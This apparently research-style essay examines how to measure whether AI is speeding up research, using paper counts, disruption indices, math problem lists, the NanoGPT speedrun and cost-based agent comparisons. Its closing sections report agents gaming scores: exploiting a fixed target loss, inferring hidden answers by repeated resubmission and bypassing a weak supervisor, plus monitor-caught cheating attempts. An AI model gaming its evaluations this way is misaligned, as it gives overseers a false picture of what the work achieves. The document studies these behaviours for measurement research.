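In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) modeled screening much as the calculation above does and found that when good candidates are rare, a change of 0.1 in the correlation between a test and the outcome in patients can offset a tenfold or even 100-fold change in the number of tests. The effect is stronger than in the table because a drug has to meet a high threshold, so finding a somewhat better candidate may be worth nothing.

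They also suggested why screening might get worse over time. A test that predicts patients' outcomes well soon leads to good treatments, so companies have little reason to keep working on that disease, and the diseases that remain are those without a good test. Something similar could happen in AI research if small models reveal the easy improvements first and the remaining ones show up only at scale.

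The comparison with drug development fails in several ways, most of which favour AI research. A small language model is the same kind of system as a large one, whereas a protein in a dish is very different from a patient. An AI company can find out within months whether an idea works in a large model, but a drug company may wait ten years for clinical trials to finish. AI companies can therefore learn which small tests to trust and improve them. They can also combine many improvements in one model, while a drug company usually needs one molecule that works by itself. A team that can use the best 50 of 1,000 ideas has more reason to test all 1,000 than a team that can use only one.

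Small-scale tests in AI can still mislead. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew about fourfold between the two scales that Gundlach and colleagues compared, so a test at the smaller scale would have greatly understated it. The AI company Prime Intellect had 18 models compete for up to eight days to speed up the training of a small language model. The company said it was not strongly convinced that the resulting methods would scale or be useful in real training.

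### Better counts

A company could instead count the experiments that changed a main training run. For each change it adopts, it would record which experiments supported the decision and whether a person or an agent proposed the idea. OpenAI's interviews already contain some of this information. According to The Rundown AI, staff credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra but said Codex had helped generate key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra.

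A count of adopted changes is close to what people mean by discovery, but it responds late and the numbers are small. A company might adopt a few dozen changes in a year, and it could raise or lower the total by splitting or merging them. Weighting each change by the training compute it saves at full scale would reduce that problem but would require more large tests.

Weighting experiments by the compute they use gives an earlier measure. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose verifying a slowdown in AI development by having companies log every workload with its processor-hours and classify it as capabilities research or something else. They think the basic version is not robust enough for this, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. A compute-weighted total is hard to inflate with trivial tests, since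 every processor-hour costs money. But it measures inputs, and one badly designed large run can outweigh hundreds of good small ones.

Companies could also report how well their small tests predict results at scale, which is the correlation r in the screening calculation. To measure this, they would have to try a random sample of rejected ideas in larger models, as well as the ones that passed. If they followed up only the highest-scoring ideas, those scores would all be similar, and the correlation would look weaker than it is.

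Progress can also be measured by timing researchers instead of counting their experiments. METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. On this measure, someone who reached a result with three well-chosen experiments would do as well as someone who reached it in the same time with 30. The pilot covered a single task, and it compared two AI models with each other, so it cannot show how much either one helps compared with working without AI.

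## Whether more papers mean more knowledge

Successful research usually ends in a paper, and anyone can count papers without access to a company's records. But the number of papers was a poor guide to the growth of knowledge even before AI could write them. People who study science have tried several better measures, though each has its own problems when used to judge AI research.

### More researchers for the same pace

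Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, leave papers out of their measure. They look at how fast something useful improves, such as crop yields or the density of computer chips, and define:

research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. Their main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which equals steady growth of roughly 35% a year. The number of researchers needed to sustain that growth rose more than 18-fold from the early 1970s, so each researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell by the same factor, or about 6.8% a year. The size of the fall depends on whose spending they counted. In their 2017 working paper, it was 8-fold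 with a narrow definition of chip research and 26-fold with a broad one.

If every chip researcher had kept publishing at the 1971 rate, the industry would have produced 18 times as many papers a year while chips improved no faster. According to the same working paper, research productivity also fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and 41-fold since the 1930s for the US economy as a whole.

According to a comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, it is odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. After 25 doublings, chips were over 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, and the next doubling would add as much density as all the earlier ones together. In absolute terms, later researchers achieved far more than their predecessors. AI progress can also be measured in either proportional or absolute terms. Compute multipliers are proportional gains, so a measure based on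 them will show falling research productivity whenever each new multiplier takes more work to find, as Cotra thinks is happening at Anthropic.

The chip figures also give reason for caution about researcher uplift. Research effort rose 18-fold over four decades while the growth rate stayed the same. An AI company that increased its research effort that much within a few years would probably speed up for a while, but it would also use up the easier ideas sooner.

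### Crowded fields

Publishing more papers can also make it harder for any one of them to influence its field. Johan Chu and James Evans studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers for *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021). In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 0.1% of papers collected 1.5% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7% when it published about 100,000. The most-cited papers in large fields also tended to stay the same from year to year. Chu and Evans suggest that readers with too many new papers to keep up with fall back on well-known ones, which makes it harder for new ideas to get attention.

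However, citations measure attention, and a field can progress while still citing the same central papers. AI researchers still cite the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and models have improved greatly since then. The finding is better evidence that paper counts are a poor measure of progress than that progress is slow. If readers' attention is the bottleneck, a field that publishes ten times as many papers will not change what it works on ten times as fast.

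### The disruption index

Park, Leahey and Funk (2021), in *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, tried to measure whether papers change a field's direction. Their study, which appeared in *Nature* in 2023, relies on a simple idea. If a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later authors will cite it without citing what it built on. If it strengthens earlier work, they will cite both. The disruption index, or CD index, is:

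CD = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

Among papers published in the five years after the one being scored, F is the number that cite it but none of its references, B is the number that cite it and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only its references. The index runs from −1 to 1. James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, while a paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham on calculating the structure of electrons scores −0.22. Both led to Nobel prizes, so a low score doesn't mean that a paper is unimportant.

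Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruption score of papers fell from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed almost constant. On this evidence, decades of growth in publishing hardly increased the number of papers that redirect a field.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, blame much of the decline on bad records. A bug in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers that scored exactly 1. In a similar open database, 97% of such papers had no recorded references. A made-up example shows why that matters:

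| Later papers that cite | References recorded | References missing |
|---|---|---|
| The paper, but none of its references (F) | 6 | 8 |
| The paper and at least one of its references (B) | 2 | 0 |
| Only its references (R) | 4 | 0 |
| CD index | 0.33 | 1 |

If a paper's reference list is missing from the database, the two later papers that also cited the older work appear to cite only the newer paper, and the four that cited only the older work aren't counted. Any paper with no recorded references and at least one citation therefore gets the maximum score. Holst and colleagues opened 100 of these papers and found that 93 did have references.

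Better record-keeping can look like a decline in disruption. Suppose the true average stays at 0.03, but the share of papers that score 1 because their references are missing falls from 30% to 5%. The measured average then drops from 0.32 to 0.08. Holst and colleagues found that the decline in disruption among papers almost disappeared once they removed those that scored exactly 1.

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, a reply to their critics, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) applied the critics' correction for missing references to the original data. The index still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, close to the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). They also found that a fifth of the critics' matched sample was non-research material that rarely cites anything, including editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides. Some foundational papers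 have no references, so removing every paper without references discards real disruption along with the errors.

The decline therefore seems real but much smaller than the original curves suggested. A drop of 0.082 is less than a quarter of the 0.36 first reported for the physical sciences, though the smaller figure also adjusts for changes in citation habits. Other measures don't all show the same decline. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of the literature, includes a study of patents in which the CD index fell steadily while a measure based on the patents' text rose and fell with the economy.

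Park and colleagues mention several studies that found rising disruption in young or fast-changing fields, including AI. That fits poorly with a simple reading of Chu and Evans, since AI is also one of the fastest-growing fields. But the disruption index can't measure how fast AI research is moving now, because it needs five years of later citations. AI writing tools could also distort the index if they lead authors to list more references. Later papers that cite the work would then be more likely to also cite one of its references, which lowers its score even if the research is equally original.

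### Papers written with AI

Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues examined about two million preprints for *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025). They trained a detector on abstracts from before ChatGPT and machine-written versions of them, then measured authors' output after their first detected use of a language model. These authors posted roughly a third more papers on arXiv, which many physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists use, and over 50% more on bioRxiv, for biology, and SSRN, for social science. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained the most, up to 89%, which suggests that much of the benefit came from easier writing in English.

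The same study found that good prose was no longer a sign of good research. More complex writing went with a higher chance of later publication in a journal or at a conference for papers written without AI, but a lower chance for papers written with it. Editors who once used fluent writing to pick out promising submissions now have to read more closely, and they have more submissions to read.

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Qianyue Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports larger individual gains, based on 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a 4.63% smaller range of topics across the field and 22% less engagement between scientists. One explanation is that AI works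 best where data is plentiful, which draws researchers to the same well-documented problems.

Neither study shows that AI caused all of the increase, since ambitious and well-funded scientists probably adopt new tools first. Hao and colleagues also cover decades of older machine learning, so their figures are weak evidence about today's agents. Still, if AI tripled the number of papers each scientist published while the field covered slightly fewer topics, a paper count would reflect the extra papers but not the lost topics.

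In June 2026, Brand found little sign of an acceleration in the totals. Papers in arXiv's AI category had more than quadrupled in recent years, but other large categories had grown much less. Much of the new work was about language models themselves, and more than 40% of the sampled computer science papers mentioned them. Papers had no more figures, tables or theorems than before.

Larger teams partly explain why individual output has risen while total output has stayed flat. Among authors who had posted papers before 2020, Brand found a clear rise in papers per person when every co-author got full credit, but hardly any when co-authors split the credit for each paper. If four people who each write one paper a year start putting all four names on every paper, each person's count rises from one to four, but the total stays at four.

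Brand also tested whether AI had made mathematics more reliable. GPT-5.4 agents checked 4,800 proofs for mistakes that authors could have caught by asking a language model. These errors had, if anything, become more common in 2025. Evidently many authors weren't yet checking their proofs with AI, even for slips in algebra.

The totals have since begun to rise. METR's note *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) reports that monthly arXiv submissions in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, compared with a monthly average of 368 in 2025. METR does not treat submissions as discoveries, and neither Brand's flat results nor this increase shows how valuable the papers were.

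### Papers written by AI

In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI submitted three papers written entirely by its system, The AI Scientist-v2, to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI. Reviewers gave one paper 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. Sakana's staff had chosen the three from a larger set and judged that none was good enough for the main conference, which accepts a much smaller share of papers.

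Later agents are far more capable, but expert reviewers still rejected the agents' papers in Kapoor and colleagues' CRUX evaluations. The workshop and CRUX results measure different things, because workshop reviewers judge whether a paper is interesting enough to discuss, while the CRUX reviewers judged how well agents could do open-ended research.

Acceptance is also partly luck. In 2021 NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, had two committees review the same 882 submissions, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Luck matters little when a paper takes six months to write, but if an agent can write one overnight, a company could submit 1,000 weak papers with a 5% chance each and expect 50 acceptances. Anyone who reports the number of accepted papers should therefore also report how many papers the system produced and how people chose among them.

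In mathematics, by contrast, AI-written papers now contain results that experts consider historic. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 42% of the results came with a complete certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Readers can therefore trust such a proof without relying on a reviewer's opinion, which isn't possible for most AI research.

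The release also shows how much depends on the unit. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having language models compare their importance in pairs. With that ranking, one can count the same release in several ways:

| What to count | Number |
|---|---|
| Papers | 722 |
| Open problems the papers address | 372 |
| Problems fully solved | about 234 |
| Results on problems in the ProofAtlas top 500 | 90 |
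| Results at the level of a Fields Medal, mathematics' best-known prize | at least 3 |

Some of the results also depend on others. The proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions relies on two other papers in the release. Counting papers gives OpenAI credit for the supporting results as well as the theorem they made possible.

The number of papers also depends on spending. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems, and Leech and colleagues put the average cost of a result very roughly between $100 and $1,000. Even if every attempt cost $1,000, including the failures, the total would be about $4 million. OpenAI could get more papers from the same model by giving it more problems, so twice as many papers would not show that the model had improved. The success rate on a fixed set of problems would be a better sign of improvement.

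### Counting discoveries instead

METR's August note skips papers where it can and counts discoveries directly. It looks for a change in the trend around January 2026. The clearest change is in software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use:

| Software | Vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
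| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |

The additional vulnerabilities found are often less serious. Of the 15 cURL vulnerabilities marked as AI discoveries, 12 had low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The security firm VulnCheck reported that disclosed vulnerabilities rose 45% in the first half of 2026 over the previous six months, while those that attackers were known to exploit rose 10%. Exploitation often comes months after disclosure, so the 10% figure could still rise. Companies have also spent heavily on finding flaws, which could increase disclosures even if AI had not become better at finding them.

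METR found no comparable change in seven long-running records of optimisation, where researchers make an algorithm faster or more accurate. One of these was NanoGPT, a contest to train a small language model quickly. Stockfish, a chess program, has gained an average of about 50 points a year on a standard rating scale since 2013, with no recent acceleration. The last four annual releases of Gurobi, a program for planning and scheduling problems, brought speed gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6%.

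Those records matter more for AI R&D than vulnerabilities do, because a faster algorithm has much the same effect as more compute. The lack of acceleration puzzled METR, since researchers had reported in January that a simple AI system improved the best results on all five optimisation problems they tried. Perhaps optimisation is harder for AI, people have spent less on it, or companies are keeping their improvements secret. Some records also change too rarely to show an acceleration within a few months. For example, Gurobi publishes one release a year, and the Hutter Prize for compressing text had no new record after October 2023.

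In mathematics, METR judged in August that discovery had accelerated somewhat, but the evidence was weak. AI had helped to solve three problems from the established lists METR followed. Status changes on the much longer list of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős are hard to interpret. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 problems on that list went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier and nobody had updated the list. Counting solutions by the date of the status change would therefore overstate the recent pace of discovery, much as missing references can distort the disruption index.

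### Famous open problems

The autumn results made METR's cautious judgement out of date within weeks. In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months. The previous record for a single year was four. Fewer than 32 were resolved from 1992 to 2025, which is less than one a year, so the rate had risen more than 60-fold.

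A list like this is much harder to inflate than a paper count. Djbinder ranked problems by how often papers mention them, which reflects the interest of many mathematicians over many years. An AI company can't add an easy problem to the list by solving it, and ten papers on one problem still count as one resolution. Well-known problems have also resisted many earlier attempts, so solving one is better evidence of ability than solving a problem that nobody had tried. Tao (2026) points out that anyone can produce open problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but solving most of them would teach us little.

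Other ways to weight problems rely more on judgement. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that the institute sorts the open problems in its benchmark into tiers of significance with the help of mathematicians. This can correct for problems that are famous mainly because they are easy to state, but the tiers depend on the opinions of a small group. ProofAtlas rates importance using language models, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the ratings of those companies' results depend partly on their own models.

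On djbinder's list, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is also evidence against the idea that AI solves only easy problems, since a single counterexample can settle a famous conjecture without much new theory.

The 60-fold rise still doesn't mean that mathematics is advancing 60 times as fast. A resolution counts the same whether it opens a new field or closes an old question, and the list doesn't cover building theories and finding good questions, which are much of mathematics. The count also has a ceiling, like a benchmark score, since at most 68 of the 100 problems remain and the same pace could last only about another year.

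Results can also overlap. OpenAI's October release included a proof that the zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. For the zeta function, the November theorem implies the October one. Someone counting results would record two advances, although the second made part of the first redundant within seven weeks.

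Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal made a broader objection in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want. For most of history the proxy worked because a person who solved a famous problem usually had to understand something new. When a model produces a 199-page proof, there may not yet be anyone who understands it. The medalists also thought that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

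Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is more enthusiastic about OpenAI's results but makes a similar point about their use. Aaronson expects mathematicians to do many new things with the ideas in the 372 results, including some of practical value, if and when they understand those ideas. Unless AI takes over that work too, the benefits will come only as fast as people can read. One could track the benefits by counting how often later work uses a result's methods, though this takes time and should exclude citations within the same release.

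Goodhart's law applies here in an unusual way. Companies that chase famous problems do solve them, so the count of solved problems stays accurate, but the chase can damage the research those problems were meant to guide. Tao compares good open problems to drinking water, which can run short in a country surrounded by ocean. He adds, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it. Researchers may then stop sharing promising directions. That would make public discussion of open problems a worse guide to what mathematicians care about, and a list based on it somewhat less useful.

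### What AI companies leave unpublished

For AI research, the largest problem with all these counts is that companies have good reasons not to publish. An AI company can gain prestige from publishing a proof about prime numbers without giving much away, but a compute multiplier is valuable because competitors don't have it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions to METR's assessment.

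Companies announce some gains from their own AI tools. METR's note cites Google DeepMind, which said in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made one part of Gemini's training code 23% faster and cut training time by 1%. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 had helped make text generation more than 15% more efficient. But companies choose which gains to announce, so outsiders can't tell whether such gains are becoming more common.

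Company policy may also slow progress in the public records that METR tracks. According to METR's note, Anthropic limits how much Claude Fable 5 helps with requests aimed at developing frontier language models. Researchers inside the company may therefore have better help than the people behind those records, and progress inside the labs could be much faster than the records show.

The number of published AI papers could even fall as research speeds up, if companies find more methods worth keeping secret. Companies could avoid this problem by recording each improvement in a dated internal register when they confirm it, along with the compute it saves. An outside auditor could count the entries and check a sample, and the companies could publish the details once the methods no longer gave them an advantage.

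## Whether leaderboard gains are real improvements

A public leaderboard for a fixed task already works much like such a register. Each record has a score and a date, and often comes with code that anyone can run. A new record has to beat every earlier one, whereas even a weak paper adds to a paper count. Records also go back years, so one can look for when progress sped up. It is harder to tell whether the method behind a record on a small task would improve a full-sized model.

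### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best-studied example is the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in May 2024. Participants train a language model with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on eight H100 processors until its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen, falls to 3.28. Everyone works on one shared script, and a change that reaches the target sooner sets a record. By March 2026, 36 people had set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to about 86 seconds, a 31-fold speedup.

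METR sorted these records by where their ideas came from. Ideas taken directly from a paper or software library made training 6.7 times as fast. One contributor, for example, gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released library function. Adaptations of existing work made training another 3.0 times as fast, and new inventions another 1.6 times. Most of the 31-fold speedup therefore came from adopting existing methods. A third of the records since January 2025 are based on a new invention, compared with one of the first 20, so a small recent gain may be better evidence of new research than a large early one.

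Progress was also uneven. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by 20% in three months. The faster pace alone doesn't show that AI had started to speed up the work. By spring 2026, only four records were credited to an AI agent, each jointly with a person. METR judged none of the four to be a deep idea, though recent human records were not much deeper. One agent did find that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. The records don't show how much people directed these agents, what the agents spent or how many attempts failed.

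### Comparing agents with people at the same cost

In July 2026 METR proposed measuring an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which it improves the result of a task by as much as people would for the same money. The agent is better value than people below that budget and worse value above it.

The first step is to estimate the cost of human labor. METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the 82 records up to April 2026. They had spent about 142 hours on six of those records, for a combined gain of 9.8%, which is roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from its code and discussion. This gave 10 hours per 1%, but the model had underestimated the hours for the six records METR could check, so METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58, which gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to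 $2,500. The cost per 1% stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, so METR treats it as constant.

The second step is to record how much an agent has gained at each level of spending. The expenditure horizon is the budget x at which:

agent's gain in % = x ÷ $2,500

Suppose an agent finds a 1% gain with its first $500 and nothing afterwards. People would gain only 0.2% for the same $500 and would need $2,500 to reach 1%, so the horizon is $2,500. Someone who used the agent for the first $500 and then hired people would save $2,000. METR treats this saving as a separate measure.

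METR started six agents, each based on a different model, from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of running experiments on 32 H100s. METR then did at least 40 re-runs of every solution that seemed to make progress. The apparent gains of the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared in the re-runs, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300.

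Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest final gain, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. At METR's estimated rate, people would have gained 4% for $10,000. METR values all human work on the speedrun at roughly $250,000, and it concluded that agents working alone had minimal effect on the speedrun's progress so far.

Some of the agents' gains would not have been useful to anyone else. The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and judged about 70% of the ideas fit to merge into the shared script. Those ideas accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's overhaul of the script's data loading, which the agent arrived at by timing each step of training. But most changes adjusted settings, and the maintainer thought these adjustments would be less useful for other models.

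The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Assumed labour cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Between the last two rows, Opus 4.8's horizon more than quadruples, but the gain at the crossing point rises only from 1.3% to 1.4%. The agent had found most of what it could find by then, and the rest of the difference comes from the price of people's time. Reports of a horizon should therefore include the gain.

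METR lists other limits. The human cost excludes the research behind ideas that contributors took from papers. METR's setup was probably inefficient, since experiments made up 70–90% of most agents' costs. But cheaper experiments would probably not have raised the largest gain by much. The method works best when progress comes in small, regular steps, while some problems need months of work before a breakthrough. It also measures only agents working alone. People now do most AI research with agents, and together they may do much better than either could separately.

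METR's dollar figures also describe older models. In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested 18 models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. The agents had no internet access and started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps after almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54% and Opus 4.8 39%. On a related test in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), earlier agents without hints recovered at most 20% of human speedups. The tests differ too much to give a growth rate, but a horizon of $3,300 is clearly not a good guide to what the best models can do now.

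### Research benchmarks with human baselines

METR had seen a similar change in the lead before, when AI agents and people were both given more time. *RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, gave human experts and AI agents seven machine learning tasks, such as making code run faster on a graphics processor. With two hours each, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as people. People scored slightly higher than agents with eight hours, and twice as high with 32 hours spread over several attempts. Agents could submit solutions more than ten times as fast, but people made better use of extra time.

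Other benchmarks from that period include MLE-bench, which uses past data science competitions, and PaperBench, in which agents reproduce published papers. They are now mainly of historical interest. The experts in RE-Bench worked for eight hours at a time, so once agents beat them at every time budget, a higher score no longer shows how much longer an expert would need to match it. Longer human attempts would restore the comparison, but they would take many hours of expensive expert time. In the speedrun, by contrast, people keep improving the record without METR having to pay them.

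The expenditure horizon also stops working if an agent stays ahead of people however much both spend, because the two curves never cross. METR would then compare the cost of each 1% gain directly. It thinks many definitions of automated AI R&D would be met if agents kept this lead across frontier research.

### Noise and selection

Training the same model twice gives slightly different losses, because each run starts from different random numbers. Prime Intellect therefore accepted a record only if the average loss of eight runs was below 3.27859, slightly under the target of 3.28. A recipe that only matched the target on average would pass about once in a thousand tries. These figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.0013 between single runs.

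Suppose an agent writes 100 variants that all have a true average loss of 3.2800, and runs each once. By the same arithmetic as in the screening calculation, the luckiest run will probably have a loss about 2.5 standard deviations below that average, or 3.2767, which looks like a comfortable success. If the agent runs that variant eight more times, those runs will probably average about 3.2800.

Repeated runs reduce the problem, but they don't remove it if enough variants reach the final test. GPT-5.5 wrote about 650 variants during METR's experiment. If an agent tested 650 worthless variants, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing, there would be a 48% chance that at least one passed.

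Noise can also hide real gains. In Prime Intellect's tests, weaker models often rejected a whole family of ideas after one bad run, and sometimes blamed an idea for a bug in their own code. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and returned to old ideas after changing other parts of the recipe. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent took its own measurement of the noise instead of relying on the estimate it was given, and these runs clustered near the top of the results. Some of the difference in agents' scores therefore comes from their skill at handling noise, which researchers also need in real experiments.

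The ranking of the models is noisy as well. Two attempts by the same model were typically 54 steps apart after 24 hours. At that point the best attempts by Fable 5 and Opus 5 were only 35 steps apart, so a single day would not have reliably shown which model was better. Prime Intellect usually started at least three attempts and continued the most promising one, which also favours lucky attempts. METR ran each of its six models only once, so the difference between horizons of $3,300 and $2,300 may be due to chance.

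Companies can make this selection before outsiders see any results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each get a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest-scoring one should appear about 20 points better than it is. A company that publishes only that score gains about 20 points without improving the model. A fresh round of votes on the chosen version would remove this advantage, as long as the company had to publish the new score.

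The speedrun has a milder version of this problem, because its history contains only successful changes. One contributor told METR they spent roughly 20 hours looking for the idea behind a 0.7% gain, mostly on ideas that failed. If agents reduce the effort that failed attempts take, records could arrive faster even if the share of good ideas stays the same. That would still be progress on the task, but the record history alone wouldn't show how much computing power it took.

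### Ideas the models already knew

An agent can also set a record by remembering improvements from its training data. METR first ran some agents from record 12, set in November 2024. Claude Opus 4.7 had learned about later records during training, and wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" before adding the idea behind record 14. GPT-5.5 made changes very similar to those in records 18, 22 and 24 without mentioning where they came from. METR left these runs out of its estimates and started again from record 78. When METR asked the models about later records, none could name any.

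A recent starting point prevents agents from copying later records, but they may still know of a relevant published idea that nobody has tried in the speedrun. Human contributors borrow from papers too, so this is legitimate progress. The borrowing matters mainly for forecasts, because an agent that is good at applying published ideas may speed up research until it has used most of them, and then slow down unless it can produce new ones.

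Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) tested this more directly. In May, agents based on Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did about 10,000 runs over two weeks. They could read other people's submissions. Opus 4.7 beat the best human result at the time, 2,930 steps to 2,990, but the agents had built heavily on human contributors' ideas. When Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, neither agent improved on the baseline. In August, when the models had no internet access, Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

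These results don't show that the agents can only copy. The speedrun may reward careful combinations of known ideas more than new ones, since a new idea often needs a lot of tuning before it beats a recipe that is already well tuned. Prime Intellect itself is unsure whether the lack of novelty comes from the contest or the models. People also lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,600 between the two tests, so large improvements were still left to find.

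AI companies could make contamination harder to detect by training their models on the speedrun. OpenAI uses a shortened version to test its models. According to METR, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it trains its models on the speedrun.

### What happened when Anthropic's agents chased a score

Some agents improve a score without doing what the task's designers intended. METR kept the speedrun's timer in a file that its agents couldn't edit, checked that each model was untrained at the start, and calculated the loss itself. The agents still found tricks that worked only because the speedrun ends at a fixed target loss. GPT-5.5, for example, stopped updating part of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. This saved time, but a normal training run has no such target, and the maintainer rejected the change as brittle.

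Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reports an experiment that shows both how well agents can pursue a score and how that score can be misleading. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 used two small public models to study how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic gave each copy its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague research direction, along with access to a shared forum and a server that scored its ideas. The copies raised the score, the share of the performance gap recovered, from the human researchers' 0.23 to 0.97.

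The agents developed these methods on data about which of two chat answers people preferred. Anthropic then tried the two best ones on other data:

| Method | Chat | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Agents' second-best method | 0.93 | 0.75 | worse than the weak supervisor alone |

The best method's gains clearly extended beyond the chat data, since even on code it scored twice the human baseline. The second method relied on the strong model's own initial predictions, which were much less accurate for code.

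The production-scale trial, in which the gain disappeared, used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's real training systems. Anthropic's summary calls the tested method the agents' most effective, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, report that it had scored 0.78 on the chat data, not 0.97. In the trial, it raised the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they had extracted the strong model's preferences poorly, and they tried only one simple way of doing so. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the best method would fail, but it shows that a high score on small models does not guarantee a useful gain at production scale.

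The scores also came from a test that the agents could use as often as they liked. Some agents tried many random starting points, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. Others worked out the hidden answers by changing one answer at a time, resubmitting everything and checking whether the score rose. On coding tasks, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked instead of using the weak supervisor. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. They found that limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten across hundreds of hours of work.

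A follow-up in August 2026 gave better evidence of transfer. Anthropic had Claude look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception and excessive flattery. The best methods also worked on tests Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. A monitoring system found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4%.

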